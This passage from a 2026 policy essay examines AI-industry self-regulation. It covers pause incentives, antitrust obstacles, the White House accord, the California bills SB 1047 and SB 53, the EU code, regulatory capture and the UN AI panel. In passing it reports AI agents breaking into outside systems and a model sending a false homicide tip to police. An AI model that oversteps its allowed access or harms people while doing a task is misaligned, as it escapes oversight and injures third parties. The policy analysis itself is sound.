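In the second column, A should wait if B waits, because 4 is better than 2, and release if B releases, because losing 2 is better than losing 5. Neither company now wants to break a joint pause or to pause alone. With these numbers, A should wait only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that B will wait too. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes the same point about governments, arguing that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained.

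Anthropic's statements about itself fit the second column better than the first. Its original safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In an essay published a few months later and quoted by Felstead, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner".

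The offer is encouraging if it is sincere, because a company that cared only about profit would refuse to pause even if its rivals did. But it doesn't yet constrain Anthropic, which can keep training until the condition is met. The February change is better evidence of whether a company's promise can be relied on. Anthropic had made the pledge voluntarily and its executives believed in the danger, yet it withdrew the pledge when keeping it might have meant falling behind. The pledge therefore failed as a lasting control, because it didn't survive a change in the market.

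Companies sometimes hold back on their own. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, after its agents' break-ins had led to lawsuits and investigations. The risk of being blamed for another incident may have been enough to stop this one release, but OpenAI could reverse the decision at any time.

In July 2026 a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* gave the idea of slowing down together a slogan. Executives can learn from a letter that others share their worry, but not whether a rival has stopped. Felstead recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. The companies' leaders took up the new slogan in September. Amodei called for slower development until safeguards could catch up, Altman agreed, and Elon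 Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right". But Amodei thought the most effective way to slow development was for the government to regulate every American frontier developer, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Even if the companies trusted one another, American law might stop them from agreeing to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds, such as deals to limit output, without hearing the companies' reasons. If five oil companies agreed to pump less, a court would not consider whether they did it to protect the climate. An agreement among AI developers to stop building and selling new models has the same form.

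Felstead applies this to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. Work resumes once the developers have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to follow.
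- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. A court could still object that one company's failed test reduces another's output.
- If they sign a formal agreement with one another, a court may condemn it automatically.

Features such as notification, verification and a penalty for cheating would make a pause believable, but they would also prove to a court that an agreement existed. INPO didn't face this problem in the same form because its members were agreeing on how to run reactors safely, not on how much electricity to sell.

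The companies could argue that safety justifies the restraint. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an engineers' association, which had banned competitive bidding because it said cheap engineering was dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, where most of the people at risk are not customers. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the actual loss, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government does not.

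The suspicion behind antitrust law is reasonable, because five companies that agreed to delay new models could also keep prices up and newcomers out. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against companies using safety to build a "moat" around their business. The FTC and the Justice Department are reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, which could make some arrangements legally safer. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute ordering developers to stop when a model reaches a specified level of danger, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy, but he doesn't expect one soon. So the private control that would do most to end the race probably needs a government's permission before it can start, in addition to any help with enforcement.

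### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, including Amodei and Musk, signed a one-page accord with President Trump. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord sets out four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check it too. An independent board committee should receive the reports and see that problems get fixed. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the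 text at length, including its concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States compares the accord with the security agreements his team used to negotiate. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. He notes that the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers. He would have struck both words from his own agreements, because nobody can prove that a company has broken a belief. The accord uses "will" only for the companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards.

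As for who checks, each company finds its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes on AI governance, objects that the accord also leaves terms such as "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined, so two auditors could inspect the same company by different standards and both be right. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna welcomes independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*

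The internal layers depend on executives who listen. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An independent board committee might have taken those warnings more seriously and is probably the most useful layer to add, though it can act only on information that reaches it.

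The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalty for a breach. The signatories will suffer some embarrassment if a journalist finds that they ignored it. The FTC is also investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the agency will demand documents and testimony from executives. A company that publicly claimed to have the four layers and didn't could face a charge of deceiving its customers, though the accord's vague wording would make the deception harder to prove.

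The administration has also started to treat part of the voluntary system as compulsory. In October Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials including Ferguson, told companies that they must report security incidents and repair any harm. Anthropic had earlier disclosed that one of its models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the task force warned (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). Emil Michael, a defence official, is building a system through which companies will report breaches and hacks. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), so it is unclear what it would do to a company that did not report an incident.

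The accord is closer to the early Responsible Care than to INPO, though its outside auditors are an improvement on the chemical programme.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company itself | Teams with staff from other plants | An auditor each company hires |
| Who learns the result | Mostly the company | All the chief executives | The company's board committee |
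| Insurance | No link | Grades affect premiums | No link |
| What a bad result costs | Little | Peer pressure, higher premiums, possible shutdown by the NRC | Nothing specified |

Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". To do that, they would have to see one another's audits, which the accord doesn't require. They could decide to share the audits at their regular meetings, which would bring the arrangement much closer to INPO.

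In 2023 several of the same companies made similar pledges to President Biden. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that officials recognised even then that pledges wouldn't be enough, and that Biden followed them with an executive order for that reason. Trump overturned the order after taking office, and the pledges didn't prevent the break-ins of 2026.

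Voluntary systems also can't force anyone to comply, however well they are worded. Trump's June 2026 executive order set up voluntary government reviews of powerful models before release, and a critic writes in Just Security that such a system can't "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". The accord likewise covers only the six companies that signed it, and only while they want to comply. Developers outside it have agreed to nothing, just as He Jiankui had not agreed to the norm he broke.

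### The deadlines

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December 2026 the task force met all six companies, and the White House announced four milestones (CNA, 2026).

| Due | What the companies agreed | What they can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | Which auditor, and what it may see and publish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models and stop them from entering other systems unexpectedly | When the controls themselves start working |
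| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether to hold it by then |

As of early December, none of the deadlines has arrived. Outsiders could at least confirm whether a company has hired an auditor and formed a team. OpenAI and Anthropic may argue that their embedded assessors already meet the requirement for an outside auditor. For OpenAI that would be a generous reading, because the accord requires the auditor to check whether the company's controls work as intended, and OpenAI gave its four assessors narrower tasks. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI might have more to do in the remaining weeks.

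The other two milestones are easier to meet on paper. A company could announce a process in December and adopt an undemanding standard in January without changing how it trains a model. INPO's members couldn't comply only on paper for long, because people who ran other reactors inspected their plants.

The task force has 120 days from adopting its charter on 15 October to settle how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' last deadline. If a company has missed a deadline by then, officials will have to decide whether to turn the four layers into law or give the company more time.

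## Does industry participation weaken the rules?

If officials turn the White House accord into law, the companies that signed it will want a say in the wording. Hauser would expect them to weaken the law, while Chilukuri would expect a worse law if they stayed out. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing legal texts from before and after companies gave their views.

A comparison demonstrates capture only if it shows that industry changed a rule's text or enforcement in its own favor and that the public was worse off as a result. The public isn't always worse off, since companies sometimes ask legislators to remove a clause that is genuinely unworkable. The public record usually shows only whether the text changed in industry's favor.

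### Two Californian bills

California's legislature passed two bills on frontier AI written by state senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024. In September 2025 he signed the second, SB 53, which is the Californian law described in earlier sections.

SB 1047 applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and have a way to shut the model down completely. Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

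Musk endorsed the bill, but most large AI companies opposed it, according to *AI companies' policy advocacy* (2025). OpenAI argued that rules on frontier models should come from the federal government. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) records that Meta lobbied against the requirements as overly broad and objected especially to risk assessments before release and to licensing. The bill contained no licensing scheme, though a company might have seen its ban on releasing dangerous models as a form of licensing.

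Anthropic instead offered its support in return for amendments. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to narrow the state's power to punish a company before its model had hurt anyone. In August the legislature did both. It also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", and removed criminal penalties for lying to the agency. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

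These amendments are about as clear a public record as exists of companies changing a bill. It is less clear that all of them harmed the public. The change to a reasonable care standard may have made the bill easier to enforce, because courts have long experience of judging whether someone took reasonable care. Removing most fines for violations that had not yet caused harm was a bigger concession, because a fine after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. But the state could still have asked a court for an injunction.

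Newsom vetoed the amended bill anyway. His main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and so might give the public a false sense of security. Taken literally, he was asking for a law that covered more models. Yet the law he signed a year later also covers only the largest ones, so this can't have been his only reason.

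### What the governor's panel advised

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom turned to three scholars: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly criticised the bill and ran a venture-backed AI start-up.

Their final report, published in June 2025, adopted the principle "trust but verify." It recommended that developers publish their safety practices, that outsiders evaluate models, that the state collect incident reports, and that the law protect whistleblowers and independent researchers who test models. The panel was wary of thresholds based on a developer's size, because a small company can build a powerful model.

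Wiener used much of this in SB 53. The table compares the two bills as the legislature passed them.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations | Models that used more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | The developer writes a protocol that has to meet a standard of reasonable care | The developer writes and publishes a framework, and has to follow it |
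| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down completely | No such duty |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, if the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Audits | Every year, by an independent auditor | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Liability | The state could sue for damages | No new liability for harm |
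| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a repeated violation, but only after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with or without harm |

SB 1047 was stricter than SB 53 in nearly every row of the table. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on computing for a model and then breaks the law in a way that injures people. Under SB 1047, it could have owed a penalty of $50 million, and $150 million the next time, in addition to damages. Under SB 53, it owes at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the penalty.

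SB 53 imposes fewer duties than the amended SB 1047 would have, but its penalties are easier to use when nobody has been hurt. A large developer that fails to publish or follow its framework can owe $1 million immediately, whereas under SB 1047 the state would mostly have had to seek a court order. SB 53 also forbids companies from making false statements about catastrophic risk.

The strongest evidence of capture concerns audits. The governor's panel of independent experts recommended outside verification, and a draft of SB 53 in the summer of 2025 required annual audits from 2030. Legislators deleted that requirement in September, shortly before they passed the bill. Anthropic endorsed the bill the same month, and Meta called it "a step in [the right] direction", while OpenAI opposed it. The deletion suited the companies and deprived the public of a check on them. Proving capture would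 also require showing who asked for the deletion, because Wiener had reason to worry about a second veto even if no company had raised the issue of audits.

### Weakened, or made possible?

One interpretation is that lobbying defeated a strong bill and companies then accepted a weak law. Another is that California has a law only because Wiener stopped fighting the companies and proposed one they could accept.

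A hypothetical example shows what the second reading assumes. Suppose a strong bill would prevent 50% of the expected harm but has a 20% chance of becoming law, while a weak bill would prevent 20% and has an 80% chance. On average, the strong bill prevents 10% of the harm and the weak one 16%, so a legislator who can promote only one should choose the weak bill. But the strong bill's chances may be low only because companies are lobbying against it. If it would have had a 60% chance without the lobbying, it would have prevented 30% of the harm on average. The legislator can therefore be right to compromise even though the lobbying has left the public worse off.

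The companies also seem to have had less power than either reading implies. Both houses had passed SB 1047 before Governor Newsom vetoed it, and a different governor might have signed it. Newsom later signed SB 53 despite OpenAI's opposition. Consent from some companies may have made that easier, but he didn't need all of them to agree.

Something similar happened in New York. Trade groups that represent Google, Meta and Amazon opposed the state's RAISE Act, and two of the groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also criticized it. Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring the text closer to California's and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter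 than California's usual deadline.

Companies can also reuse the wording of an existing moderate law for other purposes. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes Politico's account of Anthropic's leaked federal bill, under which the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. SB 53 uses the same numbers to determine which risks a company has to write about, whereas the federal draft would use them to determine when officials may act. Officials could seldom prove that a disaster was imminent in time to stop it.

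### Europe's code of practice

The European Union gave companies a formal role. Its AI Act sets out general duties for the makers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how to fulfil them. Companies don't have to sign the code, but signing is the simplest way to show that they comply with the Act.

Thirteen independent experts, most of them academics, led the drafting for the European Commission between the autumn of 2024 and July 2025. About 1,000 participants, including companies, campaigners and researchers, could comment. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts, and two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the developers privileged access. On the five-level scale, the developers were advising, though with better access than the other advisers.

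The code's second draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could consider. The final code requires companies to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The change matters little to people concerned mainly with catastrophes, but those who might be denied a job or a loan by a biased model have more reason to object.

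The rules on catastrophic risk remained fairly demanding. Signatories have to use independent outside evaluators unless their model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. They have to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, so the European code is stricter than SB 53 on both audits and deadlines. Companies took part in both processes, but in Europe independent experts did the drafting and a binding statute already existed, so a company could not remove the obligations by refusing to cooperate.

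OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. It still has to obey the Act and must show in some other way that it does.

### Influence outside the drafting room

Companies can influence a rule without attending any meeting about its text. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven mentioned officials' respect for the companies' status, and seven mentioned the media.

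These numbers are counts of experts who raised a concern, not of how often capture happened. Seventeen people are too few to represent a field, and the interviews took place before most of the laws discussed here existed. The findings are still useful to anyone who wants to keep companies out of drafting, because doing so would affect only some of the kinds of influence listed. A company that funds researchers and briefs journalists can help define the problem before a legislator asks anyone for a draft.

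Political spending is easier to count. Leading the Future, the super PAC whose affiliate Leamer runs, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 elections. Its main donors include the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

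Leading the Future and Meta therefore started the election year with about $190 million between them, more than nine times Anthropic's donation. The money may have influenced legislators even in races where it didn't change the result, since those who watched a super PAC go after Bores know they could be targeted for sponsoring a similar bill. Its influence clearly has limits, because voters in November 2026 sided against data-centre development in almost every local contest. Anthropic's donation is industry money too. If it helps elect people who pass a strict law, corporate influence will have helped produce a rule that critics of such influence like.

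### Rules that suit large companies

According to Broadband Breakfast, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, co-written by Miranda Bogen, warns about regulatory capture and "regulatory moats", or rules that keep out smaller competitors. It also notes that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and so may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. The change to the European code fits that second warning, although civil-rights groups might have lost the argument even if the companies had not taken part.

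David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes the first complaint from a very different political position. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios column reprinted by Ya Libnan, quotes him objecting to Amodei's latest proposals as obvious "regulatory capture". He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but companies that make many small custom models can't.

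His arithmetic is right if the rules apply to everyone. A $10 million audit takes 2% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $500 million, but 0.025% if it is $40 billion. Legislators can avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies, as SB 53 largely does. But some small models are dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them, so exemptions that help competition also leave some risk uncovered.

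Critics also have reason to be suspicious of the companies' timing. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, points out that American companies began asking for slower development just as Chinese models were undercutting them on price. She believes the companies are worried about both safety and their business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also thinks many of the safety concerns are sincere, but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Mixed motives are a good reason to read a company's draft closely, but they don't show that the draft is bad, just as DuPont's interest in selling substitutes didn't make the limits on CFCs a mistake.

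### Five companies, five proposals

Treating "the industry" as a single group also hides large differences between companies. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five developers.

| Company | Who could stop a release | Outside audits | State and federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that tests models and can block them | Yes, possibly with randomly assigned assessors | Federal law may override state law only if it is at least as strict as Anthropic's proposal |
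| OpenAI | CAISI would test models, with no stated power to block them | Yes, in every state law | State laws lead towards a national standard |
| Google | Nobody directly, since developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Yearly, at first on whether a company followed its own process | No explicit position on overriding state law |
| Microsoft (in 2023) | A new regulator that licenses models and the data centres that train them | Testing as part of licensing | Criticises the current patchwork of rules |
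| Meta | Nobody, since it rejects review before release | Not mentioned | Cooperation between companies and the federal government |

If Congress adopted Microsoft's licensing plan, the law would be stricter than either Californian bill. Under Meta's plan, companies would share partly trained models and technical staff with the government but could release whatever they liked. The companies want such different things that there is no single industry position for a law to move towards, so anyone alleging regulatory capture has to say which company got its way.

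Disagreements between companies can help legislators. If Meta claims that reviews before release are unworkable, officials can ask Anthropic, which wants them, how it would carry them out. In July 2026 the companies also disagreed about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed a letter from Nvidia supporting these models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips that help China build them. A regulator who heard from only one of these companies would be misled about what is technically possible.

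Anthropic's promise on state law protects states only if its own proposal is strong, because a bill that Anthropic wrote would automatically be as strict as that proposal.

Companies' positions also change quickly. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reported that in 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to shield it from state rules on frontier models and wanted any testing to be voluntary. By the summer of 2026, its chief executive had joined those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in calling for regulation of frontier models, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes their proposals as remarkably similar. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further than the position in the table by proposing shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold.

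Amodei asked Congress the same day to let the government block training as well as releases, and to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. In 2024, a company would have been unlikely to concede either a waiting period or an intelligence limit to a legislator. But these proposals come from essays and memos, and the text a company gives to legislators, such as Anthropic's leaked draft, is better evidence of what it will accept.

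### Evidence from 305 environmental decisions

A handful of AI laws can't show whether participation usually weakens rules, but environmental policy has a much longer record. Nicolas Jager, Jens Newig and colleagues gathered published case studies of 305 public environmental decisions in 22 Western democracies, including decisions about managing rivers and forests. Officials had involved the public and interest groups in these decisions to very different degrees, sometimes hardly at all.

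The researchers read each case study and scored it on the same questions: who took part, how intensively they discussed the problem, how much power they had over the decision, and how well the resulting plan or rule protected the environment. Scoring loses detail, but it allows a statistical comparison between hundreds of cases that different people studied for different reasons.

Greater participation generally went with stronger environmental protection. Giving participants real power over the decision was the most consistent predictor of stronger protection, and intensive discussion also helped. This challenges Hauser's objection to shared decisions, because if shared power usually diluted rules, it should have gone with weaker protection.

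The result applies only partly to AI because the participants differ. These processes typically include environmental groups and residents as well as farmers and companies, so a factory owner who asks for a weaker pollution limit has to persuade the people who drink the water. Anthropic, by contrast, dealt directly with a senator when it proposed amendments to SB 1047. The drafting of the European code was closer to the environmental cases because campaigners could also comment, but they had less access than the developers, and nobody outside the Commission's process had a vote.

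Officials may also share power mainly where the conflict is mild and a good outcome is likely anyway, and researchers may prefer to write up processes that went unusually well. The scores mostly measure the strength of decisions about familiar local problems, such as dirty water, where people can see the harm and correct mistakes. Nobody can use this kind of trial and error to improve rules against AI catastrophes.

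The study supports sharing decisions among opponents more than letting companies draft rules alone. Chemical companies wrote Responsible Care for themselves, and no opponents with the power to object took part.

### Advisers with ties to the industry

Scientists could provide some of that opposition if they are truly independent. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from a list the Secretary-General drew up after receiving more than 2,600 applications. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel assesses evidence about non-military AI and can't make or recommend rules.

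The UN's *Panel Members* lists people who work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, as well as a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* also counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company, and expresses doubt that the panel can avoid undue influence. Four members can't outvote the other 36, but they might still shape the passages on subjects they know best.

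The UN relies on disclosure to manage conflicts of interest on its panel. The UN's *FAQ* explains that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The UN secretariat supports the panel but cannot review or approve its findings. In remarks published by the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres told the members that conflict-of-interest safeguards would help keep their advice impartial and trusted.

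In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, contained no declarations of members' interests. It named the panel's funders, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each gave or on what conditions. They stress that this is "not evidence of capture". Their own article gives the kind of detail they want from the panel. It discloses that Dignum sat on the UN body that proposed the panel and that the website publishing the article has received money from the Omidyar Network.

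The dispute sharpened in September, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in the Byline Times article *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper's investigation.

On the UN's list, none of the 40 members has a post at OpenAI or Anthropic. But at least one indirect link of the kind Ahmed describes is public. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. Its early donors included Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017.

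That link doesn't show that a donor influenced the panel's findings. Bengio supported SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, and one wouldn't expect that of a captured scientist. Even an acknowledged conflict of interest is only a reason to check someone's work. The alleged ties are partly confirmed, but any effect on the report remains unproven, and outsiders can't investigate much further unless the panel publishes its members' declarations.

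Some other scientific bodies tell the public more about their experts' interests. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and that the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to have a similar committee, with rules about when members must step aside. The panel must write its own rules of procedure, so its members are in effect regulating themselves.

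The EU is stricter about the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act. Under the EU's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), members may not have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that the Commission could not manage such conflicts and so had to avoid them. A similar rule at the UN would probably have excluded all four members from the American companies. The UN panel could still have learned from them, because it may consult outside experts informally.

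Excluding company staff from the panel wouldn't make its evidence independent. Tucker and colleagues observe that the panel warns in its report about developers testing their own models, but bases many of its claims about AI's abilities on results from developers or people close to them. They want the panel to explain how it corrects for this and to publish its disagreements. The preliminary report presents a broad consensus, qualified only by the statement that "no member endorses every point". If readers knew which members dissented, and on what, they could check whether members with industry ties tended to take the same side.

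The UN has also given executives a separate forum. Common Dreams reported that the UN set up the AI for Good Global Commission with the International Telecommunication Union, and that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, is a co-chair and Amazon's Andy Jassy is a member. Executives speak there openly as company leaders, so governments can hear what those leaders want without mistaking it for a scientific finding.

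## What makes controls on technology last?

Keeping industry's influence out of a rule achieves little if the next government repeals it. Supporters of participation argue that leaders will defend a control they helped make and keep trying to undo one they had no part in. Political scientists' research on what happens to laws after they pass supports only part of that argument.

### Two American reforms

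In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik (2008) followed American reforms that served the general public at the expense of well-organised groups. He calls a reform sustainable if it keeps its structure and still follows its core principles when circumstances change. Kelman, who helped lead one of the reforms in the book, explains in *How to sustain reforms* (2008) that opponents often "smother" a law by adding policies that destroy its spirit, rather than trying to repeal it.

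Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and has never brought the old system back. Until then, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge, which protected the established carriers. Congress also set a date for abolishing the board, which removed the agency most likely to fight for the old system. Some of the carriers that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt, while new airlines appeared and companies invested in route networks that suited an open market. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* describes a long and bumpy transition that benefited consumers but not everyone else, and some people still want more regulation.

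The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed dozens of tax breaks for companies and wealthy investors and used the money to lower rates for millions of people, but the reform eroded. The act left Congress's procedures for passing tax bills unchanged, and the groups that had lost their tax breaks could still lobby for new ones. Most taxpayers had gained too little to keep watch. Kamarck's *Reinventing Reform* cites a presidential panel that counted more than 15,000 changes to the tax code by 2005, or about two a day.

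Patashnik concludes that reforms last when they break up the old arrangement of power and lead companies and other groups to invest in the new one. One of his cases, airline deregulation, is an awkward model for safety rules because it removed a control. A closer case in his book is the American system for limiting acid rain, which required power companies to have a tradable permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. A company with spare permits would have lost money if Congress had abolished the system. The permits became almost worthless a few years after the book came out, when court rulings and other regulations superseded the market, but emissions kept falling.

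Six American cases can't establish a general rule, and Patashnik knew how each had turned out. In a later article, *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer also warn that new laws often fail to create their own supporters. Benefits may be too small or arrive too late, and when a law passes narrowly, the losing party has reason to keep fighting it. They cite research finding that a new federal spending programme has about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, roughly one in ten would end within a decade, and the risk rises when the balance of parties in Congress changes.

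### Building business support in stages

Climate policy has tested a way to deliberately create supporters for controls. In *Winning coalitions for climate policy*, Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues (2015) advised governments to subsidise clean energy before penalising pollution. Subsidies help wind and solar companies grow, and those companies then lobby for stricter rules that hurt their polluting competitors. A carbon price might be cheaper for society if a government could simply impose one, but well-organised polluters usually block or weaken it.

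Their main evidence comes from 54 countries, states and other jurisdictions that adopted a carbon price before 2013. According to Grist's *Want a global carbon price?*, nearly two-thirds of them had first either required utilities to use renewable energy or guaranteed payments to people who produced it. That fits the theory, but the figure should be compared with the share among jurisdictions that had no carbon price. The pattern may also arise because governments that care about the climate adopt both policies, starting with the easier one.

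The United States then tried the strategy on a large scale. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits, grants and loans for clean energy, and much of the resulting investment went to districts with Republican representatives. Many Democrats expected those representatives to protect the Act. But in 2025 a Republican Congress cancelled most of the grant and loan programmes and restructured the tax credits (Bermel, *Glass Half Full*, 2026).

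Nordhaus, in *After the Green Vortex*, thinks this refutes the theory. Of the House Republicans who had asked their leader to keep the credits, 14 were still in Congress when the House voted on the repeal bill, and all 14 voted for it. He points out that two other programmes from the same period, for semiconductor factories and infrastructure, survived largely intact. Congress had passed both with Republican votes, but had passed the Inflation Reduction Act without any.

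Kupzok (2025), in *New Foreign Affairs article on IRA rollback, climate policy coalitions*, thinks the strategy is still the most promising one, because it brought together the largest climate coalitions in history. Three years was also a short test, since many of the factories were still under construction. But the episode shows that business support may not be enough to save a law when politicians have stronger reasons to repeal it.

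### Why a stake in the law isn't a say in it

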